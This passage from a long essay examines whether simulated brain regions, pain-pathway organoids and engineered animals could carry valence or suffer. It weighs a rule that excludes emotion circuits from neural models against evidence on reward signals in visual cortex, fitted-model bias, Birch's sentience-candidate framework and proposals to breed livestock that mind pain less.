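As before, *g* is how much the listed circuits amplify an injury signal *s*, and *r* is the badness that arises without them. The new term, *b*, is how strongly they suppress *r*. Deleting the circuits sets both *g* and *b* to zero, which leaves *r* at full strength.

Suppose that *g* × *s* is 3 and *r* is 8, on an arbitrary scale. If the restraint is weak, with *b* at 0.25, the intact brain has an unpleasantness of 3 + 6.4 = 9.4, and deleting the circuits brings it down to 8. If the restraint is stronger, with *b* at 1, the intact brain has 3 + 4 = 7, and deleting the circuits *raises* it to 8. In general, deletion makes things worse whenever

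*r* × *b* ÷ (1 + *b*) > *g* × *s*

Nobody has measured these quantities, and real circuits are unlikely to combine so simply. Still, the formula may explain why the results from mice and patients seem to conflict. Corder and colleagues silenced a selected group of amygdala cells that respond to injury, which would lower *g* and might leave *b* unchanged, whereas a virus or a stroke destroys both the amplifier and the brake.

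In a model of visual cortex alone, *r* may well be zero, so a missing brake would have nothing to release. The formula gives more cause for concern about a simulation of a whole brain, including the brainstem, from which a modeller has removed the insula, cingulate and amygdala to prevent suffering. If such a simulation could feel anything, it might feel pain as Roger did in the ice water, and be less able than an intact brain to reduce it.

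## Whether models of sensory and motor regions would carry valence anyway

Roger may have felt the ice water because other tissue had taken over from the regions he lost. A model of visual cortex might carry valence without any such takeover. In a healthy brain, signals about reward, punishment and emotion constantly reach the regions that handle sight and movement, so a model copied from those regions could contain traces of those signals from the start. Premise 3 is that a model without the listed circuits does not come to suffer by other means, and these traces are one obvious way it could be false.

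### Reward signals in visual cortex

In 2006 Marshall Hussain Shuler and Mark Bear reported on neurons in the primary visual cortex of rats, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The rats wore goggles that flashed a light, and a drop of water followed after a delay. According to MIT News, the neurons at first responded only to the light, but as the rats gained experience, many stayed active after the light went out, until the water arrived. Researchers had seen such signals elsewhere in the brain, but never in a region they thought of as purely visual.

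Visual cortex needs input from another region to learn the signal. Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021), in *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, explain that the basal forebrain, a group of cell clusters near the base of the brain, releases acetylcholine into the cortex after events such as a drink or a shock. If researchers destroy the fibres that release it in visual cortex, the neurons there cannot learn when water will arrive. If they instead activate the fibres at a fixed delay after a flash, the neurons learn that delay. According to the review *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, acetylcholine affects learning a new interval but not expressing an old one, so visual cortex can produce the signal without this input once learning is over.

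Gavornik, Hussain Shuler and colleagues (2009), in *Learning reward timing in cortex through reward dependent expression of synaptic plasticity*, proposed that the connections between visual neurons store the intervals before a reward. They showed in a simulation that reward-driven changes to those connections are enough to learn the intervals. If they are right, a modeller who copied the wiring of a trained animal's visual cortex would also copy the animal's expectation of water.

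Punishment seems to weaken the responses of visual neurons without teaching them its timing. Monk and colleagues gave six mice a mild shock to the tail 1 or 1.5 seconds after a flash. The neurons did not learn the interval. Their response to the flash weakened, and fewer of them stayed active after it. In other mice, a harmless second flash replaced the shock, and the responses grew. The team chose a mild shock to avoid exciting visual neurons directly, so a stronger one might do more.

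Reward signals extend beyond the primary visual cortex. In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from six visual areas in 54 mice, which licked a spout for water when a picture changed. They counted a neuron as reward-modulated only if its response when the mouse earned water differed both from its response when the mouse missed a change and from its response when the same pictures played with no task and no water. About 20% of the 54,039 recorded units (single cells, or small clusters that the probe could not separate) passed both tests. In primary visual cortex, 86% of the reward-modulated units fired less around the time of the reward, but in the highest-level of the six areas only about half did.

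Mice lick to drink, and licking also affects neurons. In these recordings the water typically arrived within 10 milliseconds of a lick, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the water from that of the lick. Souza and colleagues compared rewarded licks with bouts of licking that brought no water, and between 75% and 89% of the reward-modulated units in each area responded differently to the two. This suggests that licking does not fully explain the responses, but the mice also saw different pictures after the two kinds of lick.

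The cleanest evidence comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes. *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice* (Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder, 2023) reports that a water reward on one trial changed how about 20% of the visually responsive neurons responded to the picture on the next trial. Neither licking nor pupil size could explain the change.

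A brain signal that responds to reward may not distinguish good events from bad ones. In *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment*, Szadai, Pi and colleagues (2022) trained mice to lick for water after one tone and not to lick after another, when licking brought a puff of air. They recorded cells that mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, which lets neighbouring cells respond more strongly. In visual, motor, touch and parietal cortex, 73% of the responsive cells reacted to both the water and the puff, and cells that reacted strongly to one tended to react strongly to the other. These cells seem to signal that something important has happened, and a brain needs such a signal to learn from both good and bad events.

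### Feedback across the whole brain

Most studies record from a few regions that the researchers already suspect are involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, instead placed 699 probes on a grid across the brains of 139 mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 279 brain areas. Its summary counts 621,733 neurons, but that figure includes clusters of cells. Only 75,708 are well-isolated single neurons, and the main analyses use the 201 regions with enough of them.

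The mice turned a small wheel to bring a pattern to the centre of a screen. They received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for an incorrect one. A simple statistical decoder could distinguish correct trials from incorrect ones in nearly every region, often almost perfectly, using activity from the 200 milliseconds after this feedback. By contrast, when the team held other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the pattern was on.

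The two outcomes differed in more than being good or bad, which weakens this as evidence of valence throughout the brain. Mice lick when water arrives, and after a reward many regions showed a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second that closely followed the licking. The noise burst also excited auditory regions because it was a sound. Meshulam and colleagues think movement may account for much or most of the reward response. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) lend support to this in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, where they predicted neural activity in many regions using only video of the animals moving.

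Meshulam and colleagues suggest two experiments that could separate reward from movement. One is to stimulate the dopamine system directly, so that the animal gets a reward without having to lick. The other is to let the animal drink its fill, so that it makes the same movements for water it no longer wants.

Many brain regions also encode expectations. In the same task, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, and then the favored side switched. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that at least 20% to 30% of regions, including primary visual and motor cortex, encode the mouse's estimate of which side is more likely. This shows that what an animal has learned about its situation is not confined to a few central regions, although an expectation about a pattern's position is not a feeling.

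### Emotional pictures and pain relief

Researchers have found more detailed information about emotion in human visual cortex. In 2019 Philip Kragel and colleagues built an artificial network that sorted film clips by the emotion they evoke. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, the network could tell apart 11 categories of emotion, and activity in the occipital cortex, the mostly visual region at the back of the head, distinguished those categories better than activity elsewhere in the cortex.

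The occipital cortex also analyses what a picture shows, and frightening pictures look different from romantic ones. A pattern of activity there could therefore reveal a picture's category because it reflects the viewer's feeling or visual details such as teeth and claws. The same paper's experiment does not settle which, because its volunteers rated the pictures rather than their own feelings.

Motor cortex has a more direct connection with pain. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* lists it among the most effective places to stimulate for chronic pain, although the results are unreliable. In 2022 Gan and colleagues traced two pathways behind this effect in mice with nerve injuries. Layer 5 cells connect with the zona incerta and periaqueductal grey, and make the animal less sensitive without changing how unpleasant the pain is. Layer 6 cells reach the nucleus accumbens, part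 of the reward system, through the thalamus and reduce the unpleasantness. *Opioid- and NMDA-receptor-dependent neural plasticity mediates long-term analgesia from motor cortical stimulation* reports another route, from layer 5 to the lower brainstem. When researchers silenced layer 5 cells during magnetic stimulation, the mice got no lasting relief.

These studies show that a motor region can change how bad pain feels, but the change probably happens elsewhere. In people, stimulating motor cortex releases the brain's own opioids in the cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal grey, and the amount released correlates with the amount of relief. A model of motor cortex alone would contain the cells that trigger relief but no pain for them to relieve.

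### Modules, modes and distributed codes

Whether any of this threatens premise 3 depends on how brains produce valence. If a few dedicated groups of cells produce it, the signals in visual cortex are only copies of theirs, and a rule that excluded every such group could work. If many regions produce it together, each may contribute a part, and excluding valence would mean excluding most of the brain.

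Recordings from single cells support the idea that at least some brain regions have groups of cells dedicated to valence. In the monkey amygdala, some cells fire more for cues that signal juice, and others fire more for cues that signal an air puff. When juice is coming, the first group fires faster and the second fires more slowly. The mouse amygdala cells that Corder and colleagues silenced are also consistent with dedicated groups.

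In a 2019 review called "Affective valence in the brain: modules or modes?", Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguished modules, which always produce the same valence, from circuits with modes, which can produce either valence depending on their chemistry and the animal's situation. His main example is the nucleus accumbens of rats. Blocking the neurotransmitter glutamate near the front of its outer part, the shell, makes a rat eat, while blocking it near the back makes the rat act afraid. But in a threatening place, blocking it near the front produces fear as well. If circuits like this are common, we could not tell whether a modeled region's states were good or bad just from knowing which region it was.

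Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, tested a still more flexible view by pooling 397 brain-scanning studies with 6,827 participants. They looked for regions whose activity rose or fell steadily from bad to neutral to good things, and for regions that responded only to good or only to bad things. The first search found one candidate area, in and around the front of the cingulate cortex, and the second found none. Many regions responded to both good and bad things, including the insula, amygdala and cingulate, but also the supplementary motor area and part of the visual cortex, which models could include under the exclusion rule. The left amygdala and left insula responded more to bad things, but not exclusively. A classifier using whole-brain data correctly identified whether a study had used pleasant or unpleasant material 52% of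 the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The 52% is weaker evidence against modules than it seems. In a scan, cells that respond to juice and cells that respond to air puffs, lying side by side, would look like a single region that responds to both. Lindquist and colleagues also had only the published locations of peak activity, and expanding each into a sphere, as they did, discards most of the pattern. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* suggests that the places that track pleasantness vary with the sense involved, so averaging studies of faces, smells and sounds could hide real differences.

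Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, avoided much of this by scanning the same volunteers during painful pressure, painful heat, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. Each stimulus came at four intensities, and the volunteers rated them all on one scale. The team found a shared pattern that tracked unpleasantness whatever its source, spread across the midline of the brain, the forebrain, the insula and the somatosensory cortex. Other patterns, largely in early sensory pathways, were specific to each type of stimulus. Both kinds helped predict how bad people felt, and they tracked negative feeling rather than just arousal.

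This result is the most difficult one in the scanning literature for the exclusion rule. The rule allows models to include somatosensory cortex, which holds part of the shared pattern, and early sensory pathways, which hold much of the patterns specific to each sense. But a pattern can predict a feeling without helping to produce it. For example, if a noise becomes more unpleasant as it gets louder, activity in the auditory cortex that tracks its loudness will also track its unpleasantness.

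In *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) propose a stricter standard. A neuron that encodes valence must respond differently to good and bad things, and their sensory features must not explain the difference. For instance, it should respond similarly to sugar water and the smell of a mate, but differently to the smell of a predator. They discuss six experiments on the ventral hippocampus, a region involved in fear and anxiety, where Biane and colleagues found neurons that encoded particular stimuli but no general code for good and bad. Mohanta and Tye expect most circuits that deal with valence to work this way, connecting each stimulus to its own response without first encoding it as good or bad.

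None of the recordings from mouse visual cortex clearly meets Mohanta and Tye's standard for valence coding. The cells that Szadai and colleagues recorded responded to water and air puffs alike. Souza and colleagues studied rewards but no punishments, and the feedback in the brain-wide map differed in sound and movement as well as in value. Mohanta and Tye place valence coding in the basolateral amygdala, the nucleus accumbens, the ventral tegmental area (a source of dopamine) and the dorsal raphe nucleus (a source of serotonin). The exclusion rule names only the amygdala, so it would need to cover more regions even if valence is handled by specialised modules.

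### How a fitted model absorbs a missing region

A small example shows how a model of visual cortex can take in the influence of regions that nobody recorded. A mouse sees either vertical or horizontal stripes. Vertical stripes usually come before a drop of water, and horizontal ones before a puff of air to the face. One neuron in its visual cortex receives the same drive from the eyes in both cases, enough for 10 spikes per second. Input from outside visual cortex adds 3 spikes when the mouse expects water and removes 3 when it expects a puff:

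activity = 10 + 3 × expectation

Here expectation is +1 for water and −1 for a puff. The modeller records the neuron and the stripes, but not the expectation, so the model has to make do with the stripes:

prediction = baseline + weight × stripes

Stripes are +1 when vertical and −1 when horizontal, and each appears half the time. The computer now picks the baseline and the weight that make the predictions most accurate. An ideal record of what the eyes contribute would have a weight of 0, because the eyes drive the neuron equally in both cases. But the stripes help to predict what the mouse expects, and what the mouse expects changes the neuron's activity, so the best weight is

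weight = 3 × (share of trials where expectation matches the stripes − share where it doesn't)

If the mouse expects the usual outcome on 90% of trials, the weight is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. The model predicts 12.4 spikes for vertical stripes and 7.6 for horizontal ones, as if the neuron simply preferred vertical stripes. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on how closely the stripes and the expectation go together:

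| Trials where expectation matches stripes | Fitted weight | Prediction for vertical | Prediction for horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 13 | 7 |

The first row suggests pairing stripes and outcomes at random as a precaution, so that the stripes no longer predict the outcome and the weight falls to 0. But a model may have other inputs, such as the neurons' own recent activity, which some versions of OmniMouse use. In the example, if a neuron's activity was 7 spikes a moment ago during vertical stripes, the mouse expects a puff on this trial, so the model can recover the expectation even if the pairing is random. Pupil size would help the model less, because pupils can widen before either water or a puff.

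The information the model absorbs also depends on what the outside input carries. If that input added 3 spikes before both water and puffs, as the results of Szadai and colleagues would suggest for some cells, the model would predict 13 spikes in both cases. It would have absorbed the outside input completely and still contain no information about which outcome was good.

*Inpainting the Neural Picture* describes a model built to do something similar. It infers activity in areas that nobody recorded in a particular mouse, after training on 21,568 neurons from eight areas in 20 of the mice in the brain-wide map. To test it, its makers hid one recorded area in each session and compared the inferred activity with the recorded activity. None of the eight areas was the insula, the cingulate or the amygdala, but the same approach could in principle be used with them. A modeller could then leave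 the amygdala out of a new animal's recordings and have the model infer its activity.

The model of the stripes neuron captures much less than that. Suppose the experimenter swaps the outcomes, so that vertical stripes now come before the puff. The mouse soon learns this, and its neuron's average response to vertical stripes falls from 12.4 to 7.6, but the fitted model still predicts 12.4. If the mouse drinks until it no longer wants water, its neuron may stop responding to the prospect of a drink, but the model's prediction again stays the same. The model includes the effect of the mouse's expectations on one neuron during the recordings, but nothing that could form or revise an expectation.

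The 2025 mouse visual cortex model probably captured little valence-related activity, because its mice watched films and were not trained to associate pictures with water or a puff of air. A future model fitted to recordings from trained animals could capture much more, and someone who checked only which regions were recorded would not notice.

### Information about valence and valence itself

An experimenter may be able to work out from a model's activity whether the mouse expected water, although nothing in the model is good or bad for anyone. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39 °C carries information about a patient's fever without being hot itself. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* draws a related distinction in people, between feeling happy at the sight of a family photo and knowing that it is a happy photo.

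Ordinary image-recognition software can easily acquire information about emotion, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* examined a network that had learned only to name the objects in photographs. The researchers showed it emotional pictures and found units in every layer that responded selectively to emotional content. A network with the same structure but random connections had no such units, so they came from learning about objects. Amplifying the units made the network better at recognising emotion, so they contributed to that ability.

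Someone who thinks a visual cortex model could have valence can reply that, if valence is a pattern spread over many brain regions, activity in sensory cortex may be part of the feeling, whereas a thermometer's reading is separate from the patient's temperature. Čeko and colleagues needed both the sensory patterns and the shared one to predict how bad people felt, which fits that view. Signals in visual cortex may also guide behaviour. Monk and colleagues note that earlier work linked reward timing there to when animals act to get water. On theories that define valence by its causal role, a large enough network could come to fill that role without anyone planning it.

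The opposing case is that the signals have fewer effects in the model than in the animal. In the mouse, the expectation of a puff affects whether it licks, what it attends to and what it learns. In the fitted model, the same information only changes a predicted number of spikes. Even if activity in visual cortex is part of a feeling in a whole brain, it need not be a feeling on its own. For models that only predict recordings, this seems the stronger case.

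The two sides disagree about what would happen if someone changed the signal, so an experiment could help to decide between them. It would have four steps:

1. Find a direction in the model's activity that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and check that it also separates outcomes that look, sound and taste different from those used to find it. This follows the standard that Mohanta and Tye set for neurons.
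2. Push the activity in that direction, and compare the results with an equally large push in a random direction.
3. See whether the push changes what the model seeks or avoids and what it learns, including whether it later avoids the situation in which the push happened. This is the artificial counterpart of conditioned place aversion.
4. Change what the model needs, as when a thirsty mouse drinks its fill, and see whether the signal and the behaviour change together.

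The second and third steps must accompany the first because a change in behaviour alone could be a reflex. Mohanta and Tye point out that stimulating many circuits makes an animal approach or retreat even though the cells in those circuits have no general code for good and bad.

The stripes model fails at the third step because it has nothing to seek and no way to learn once its weights are fixed. This failure is informative but not quite conclusive, because a completely paralysed patient can't seek or avoid anything either and can still be in agony. The agony would change what the patient attends to, remembers and hopes for, so researchers could look for similar internal effects in a model that can't act. But such a signal would have very little to change in a network that only outputs a predicted firing rate.

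Passing all four steps would show that the model has functional valence, but not that it feels anything. The result would still give an overseer good reason to treat the model more cautiously than its list of regions suggests.

The models most likely to pass combine regions. The exclusion rule allows models of visual cortex and motor cortex, and it does not stop anyone from joining the two, using them to control a simulated mouse and training the whole system with rewards. The weight of 2.4 that the visual part acquired from a real mouse's expectations could then make the simulated mouse steer towards vertical stripes. If the system kept learning, it could revise that preference when the outcomes changed, which the original model could not do.

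## Precedents in living tissue: pain-pathway organoids and animals engineered to suffer less

Biologists already grow separate pieces of nerve tissue, choose which ones to include and let them connect, much as a modeller might join a visual cortex to a motor cortex. One laboratory has built much of the human pain pathway this way, without the regions that most researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain. Philosophers have also argued since 2009 about whether to engineer animals that mind pain less. Both cases depend on the same premises as the exclusion rule, but they involve living cells, so the objection that software can't feel doesn't apply to them.

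### A pain pathway in a dish

A neural organoid is a small ball of nerve tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They can make each one resemble a particular region of the nervous system. When they place several side by side, the cells grow into one another and connect, and the organoids fuse into an assembloid. In *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* (2025), Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues describe an assembloid that reproduces the route from the skin to the cortex.

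Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain*, explains how Sergiu Pașca's team built the neural pathway. They turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells, then used chemical signals to produce four kinds of organoid. One resembled the dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory cells beside the spine whose fibres reach the skin. The others resembled the back of the spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each was a little over 2 mm across and had close to a million cells. The team lined up one of each kind, and about 100 days later the four had fused into a string almost a centimetre long, with nearly 4 million cells.

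The team checked the wiring with a rabies virus, which spreads between connected neurons. Sensory cells had connected to spinal cells, and spinal cells to thalamic cells. Waves of activity also began to run spontaneously along the string, from the sensory organoid to the cortical one. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, set off waves immediately when the team applied it to the sensory organoid.

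The team then altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mostly on pain-sensing nerve cells outside the brain. Some people inherit an overactive version and suffer extreme pain. Others have no working version and feel no pain, including the two volunteers whose "pain matrix" responded normally to pinpricks. Assembloids with the overactive channel produced more frequent waves and excessive synchrony. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory cells still fired in response to a painful chemical, but the rest of the circuit no longer fired in step with them.

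That last result suggests that finding active injury-sensing cells in a simulation would not be enough to show that it feels pain. Those cells were active even in a circuit that copies the nerves of someone who can't feel pain. The circuit's difference from a typical one showed up only in the timing of activity across the whole pathway.

### Whether the assembloid feels anything

Pașca told Goldman that the assembloids "don't 'feel' any pain". They transmit signals, but other brain centres would have to process those signals further before anyone experienced something unpleasant. The assembloid contains no organoids resembling those centres.

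Pașca's reasoning assumes that suffering needs the missing regions (premise 2) and that the four regions in the dish don't produce it by some other means (premise 3). Roger's case makes premise 2 hard to accept as stated. The assembloid also has rough counterparts of two regions that Roger largely kept, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex.

Pașca is still very probably right that the assembloid feels nothing, but there are better reasons to think so than the missing emotion circuits. After a few months, the tissue corresponds to an early stage of fetal development. It has no brainstem, which humans need to be awake, and it has nothing to seek or avoid.

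The exclusion rule would bar a software copy of the assembloid because the copy would be a nociceptive pathway, even though the main argument for the rule implies that the copy is harmless. A supporter could defend the ban as a precaution in case premise 2 is false. That is reasonable, especially since the nociceptive pathways are the only part of the list that Roger still had, but it means giving up a model that the supporter has no other reason to fear.

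The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* quotes a researcher, Bannister, who agrees that the assembloid can't model the experience of pain. The assembloid carries signals upwards but lacks the descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts nociception in the spinal cord. Bannister would like to see a model with both pathways. In mammals, much of the descending pathway runs through the periaqueductal grey and the lower brainstem. Adding it would bring in some of the tissue that midbrain accounts of feeling treat as essential, without adding any insula, cingulate or amygdala.

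### Phantom pain

Birch (2024) argues in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, written before the assembloid study, that tissue in a dish might come to harm even though it has no body to injure. People who have lost a limb often feel pain in it, so the brain's pain mechanisms can be active without any injury to the part that seems to hurt. An organoid might develop similar mechanisms, or those of thirst, hunger and cold, and its surroundings might then set them off unpredictably.

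Birch's example doesn't refute Pașca, because an amputee still has the emotion circuits that are missing from the assembloid, which has only the incoming signals. Some phantom pain also starts in the cut nerves of the stump, so it does have a bodily source. The example is more of a problem for anyone relying on the ban on nociceptive pathways alone, because a simulated brain with no input from the skin might still generate pain internally.

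### Five reasonable views of what sentience needs

Birch leaves open which theory of sentience is correct. He argues that scientists who disagree about this can still agree on which answers are reasonable, and he calls this agreement a "meta-consensus". He counts five positions as reasonable and orders them by how widely sentience would extend among animals under each.

| Position | What sentience needs | Which animals could have it |
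|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms distinctive to primates, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms distinctive to the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something that does similar work in other animals | Mammals and others, such as birds |
| R4 | Circuits below the cortex, centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
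| R5 | The same circuits, or something that does similar work in other animals | Vertebrates and others, such as insects |

When making policy, Birch would set aside views outside this range, such as the view that a spinal cord can feel by itself or that only creatures with language can feel. He would also rule out judging by size. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons compared with 16 billion in the cortex, but people born without one can develop fairly normally apart from problems with movement. Bees have only about a million neurons, and Birch thinks their sentience is a realistic possibility, so an organoid's small size is little reassurance.

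None of the five positions mentions the insula, the cingulate or the amygdala. Damasio, whom Birch places between R3 and R4, comes closest, because he stresses the insular and somatosensory cortex as well as the midbrain. Birch's positions are about sentience, not consciousness alone, so a supporter of the exclusion rule can't explain the omission by replying that they concern consciousness in general and that the listed circuits are what make it unpleasant. If researchers widely agreed that sentience needed an insula or an amygdala, one of the five positions should include that requirement.

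The range also poses a problem for the part of the exclusion rule that says what may be included. Victor Lamme's theory, one of those Birch assigns to R3, links consciousness to signals that loop back within sensory areas, and Lamme mostly studies vision. On that theory, visual cortex is a natural place to look for consciousness, although seeing something is different from being bothered by it.

West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, objects that Birch leaves important moral judgements to scientists who are not accountable to the public. Whether a possibility is too remote to act on depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. West would replace the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation, which collects experts' opinions in a structured way and makes their value judgements visible. The same objection would apply to whoever decides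 which circuits belong on an exclusion list.

### Sentience candidates and the brainstem rule

Birch's central idea is the "sentience candidate". A system is a candidate if the evidence meets two conditions:

1. It points to a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
2. It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design precautions.

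Birch's second condition calls for enough evidence to say what might go wrong and what would help, because a regulator can't act on a vague worry that something might have feelings.

To apply the idea to organoids, he starts from a claim common to all five positions, that a human without a working brainstem feels nothing. Surgeons rely on this when they take organs from donors who meet the criteria for brain death. The positions differ on whether the brainstem helps produce feeling or merely makes it possible, the way a power cable lets a computer run.

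Birch derives the brainstem rule from this. An organoid is a sentience candidate, however small it is, if it develops or grows connections into a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would count too. Birch claims only that at least one reasonable theory implies that such an organoid is probably sentient. He allows that other theories might give reasons for concern about organoids without a brainstem.

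By this standard, organoids in 2024 were not candidates, and the pain assembloid isn't one either. But Birch describes some early warning signs. Trujillo and colleagues kept cortical organoids alive for 10 months and found that their bursts of synchronised activity grew stronger and more frequent. A statistical model trained only on brain recordings from premature babies estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. This doesn't make the organoids equivalent to a baby's brain, because the model was designed to pick up any similarities that existed. Giandomenico and colleagues placed organoids next to a mouse's spinal cord and muscle, and the organoids grew connections to the cord and made the muscle contract. A laboratory could in future do the same with a mouse's whole brainstem, and Birch thinks the result should count as a candidate.

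Other researchers disagree about how near the danger is. *Neural Organoids* argues that current cortical organoids lack the nociceptors, sensory integration and range of behaviour that would justify comparing them with sentient animals. The pain assembloid, developed since then, has nociceptors but not the range of behaviour. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Hank Greely says he is not worried yet, but that a future assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids would be a different matter. The geneticist Alysson Muotri is among the few who think that organoids may already be conscious in their own way.

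Birch suggests two responses once a type of organoid becomes a sentience candidate. The stricter one is a ban, temporary or indefinite, on making that type. He compares it to Britain's 14-day limit on human embryo research, under which society accepts losing some knowledge to avoid even a small risk of experimenting on sentient embryos. The ban should be narrow, so that safer work on simpler organoids can continue.

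The other response is to allow the research but review it the way countries review animal research. In Britain, scientists would have to show an ethics board that the likely benefits justified the risk of suffering, and that a simpler organoid without brainstem structures wouldn't be enough. Birch's main reason is that it would be inconsistent to forbid an experiment on tissue that might feel while permitting the same experiment on a mouse, which certainly does.

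His consistency argument also applies to software. If a rule stopped a laboratory from simulating an amygdala and the laboratory used live mice instead, the rule would have replaced a speculative harm with a definite one. Review boards may struggle to weigh such choices in time, though. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) reports a growing recognition that existing oversight, including institutional review and occasional advice from national academies, can't keep up with the technology.

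### Animals that would mind pain less

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), Adam Shriver, a philosopher then at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed replacing farm animals with animals engineered to sense pain but suffer little or not at all from it. He looked for a technical solution because more animals were suffering on factory farms than when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. The engineered animals would still need to sense pain because an animal that felt none would injure itself, as people without working Nav1.7 often do.

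Shriver drew on genetics as well as the experiments in which damage to the cingulate removed rats' aversion to painful places. In 2002, Min Zhuo's laboratory and colleagues had reported on mice that lacked AC1 and AC8, two enzymes that help strengthen connections between neurons. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but showed much less of the lasting sensitivity that usually follows an injury. The sensitivity returned when the researchers injected the cingulate with a drug that stimulates related enzymes.

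These mice are weaker evidence for the proposal than they first seem, because an animal whose paw stays less sensitive after an injury may have less pain, rather than finding the same pain less unpleasant. A 2008 study by Yan-Gang Sun, Zhou-Feng Chen and colleagues came closer to what Shriver wanted. Mice without the P311 gene still detected painful stimuli normally, but they were less inclined to avoid a place where formalin had hurt them.

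In 2019 Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel extended the idea to laboratory animals in *No Pain, No Gain?*, which defends engineering most of them to suffer less. They argue that if scientists are going to continue with painful experiments, they should use the engineered animals when these would serve the purpose equally well. The obvious exceptions are studies of pain itself.

Roger's case suggests that the circuits may be redundant, and an animal that lacks a gene from conception has its whole development to compensate. Breeders can check for compensation by giving the engineered animals the same place aversion tests as their normal relatives, at several ages, and by seeing whether they choose food that contains a painkiller. The proposal also doesn't require suffering to disappear, since an animal that suffered half as much would still be better off. The exclusion rule is more demanding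 because its supporters want to say that an allowed model doesn't suffer at all.

A more practical worry for laboratories is that engineered animals would give misleading results. Pain affects sleep, appetite, movement, stress hormones and the immune system, so a drug might work differently in a mouse that doesn't mind its wound. But untreated pain distorts results in the same ways, and so do the usual painkillers, such as opioids, which slow the gut and can suppress immune responses. The sensible comparison is therefore with ordinary mice that are in pain or on painkillers, and researchers could run a study in both strains to see whether the difference matters.

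The proposal also fits uneasily with the "3Rs" that guide animal research in many countries: replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. Refinement usually means changing what people do to an animal, but the proposal would change the animal itself. William Russell and Rex Burch, who introduced the 3Rs in 1959, defined refinement as a decrease in the incidence or severity of inhumane procedures. A procedure is arguably less severe if the animal minds it less, so their definition could be read to include engineering the animal.

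Reduction is a harder problem. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 mice a year and each suffers 10 units on some scale. Engineered mice that suffer 6 units each would cut the total from 10,000 to 6,000. But if an ethics committee found the lower figure reassuring and approved 2,000 mice, the total would rise to 12,000. The committee could prevent this increase by deciding to hold the number of mice fixed. Birch points out that the number of animals in research has increased drastically over 50 years in which nearly everyone endorsed the 3Rs.

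The last objection is that the idea assumes hedonism, the view that a life goes well or badly only according to how it feels. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed hens born blind, which seem to cope better with crowding than sighted hens. If feelings were all that mattered, farmers who keep hens in crowded sheds ought to breed blind ones. Many people find that repugnant, and they may feel the same about a pig that doesn't care about its injuries.

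Shriver's argument holds even if suffering isn't all that matters, because the alternative is a normal animal in the same shed, which is just as confined and suffers more. Clare Palmer added in 2011 that engineering usually brings a different animal into existence, so no particular hen loses its sight. Likewise, a model of visual cortex isn't a damaged version of a complete mind that would otherwise have existed. But Thompson's hens suggest that a being can lack something important without feeling the lack, a difficulty that Chalmers's Vulcans also raise for premise 1. Some critics also fear that a technical fix would make factory farming easier to defend and so prolong it.

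### Mice with human tissue in place of a cortex

Livestock engineered to suffer less are still only a proposal, but researchers have raised mice without most of their cortex. Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues described the mice in *Nature* in September 2026. According to Cottier, in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*, the team deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, which is needed for memory. The mice were born with brains about half the normal volume. The team then placed four human cortical organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space. Within a few months, these had grown to about 4 million neurons and sent fibres as far as the spinal cord.

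The team wanted to study disease, not to reduce suffering. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) explains that they used the mice to model a shortage of oxygen around birth, which can cause cerebral palsy in people. Ordinary mice tolerate low oxygen well, but NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the mice with human tissue had trouble walking after exposure to it.

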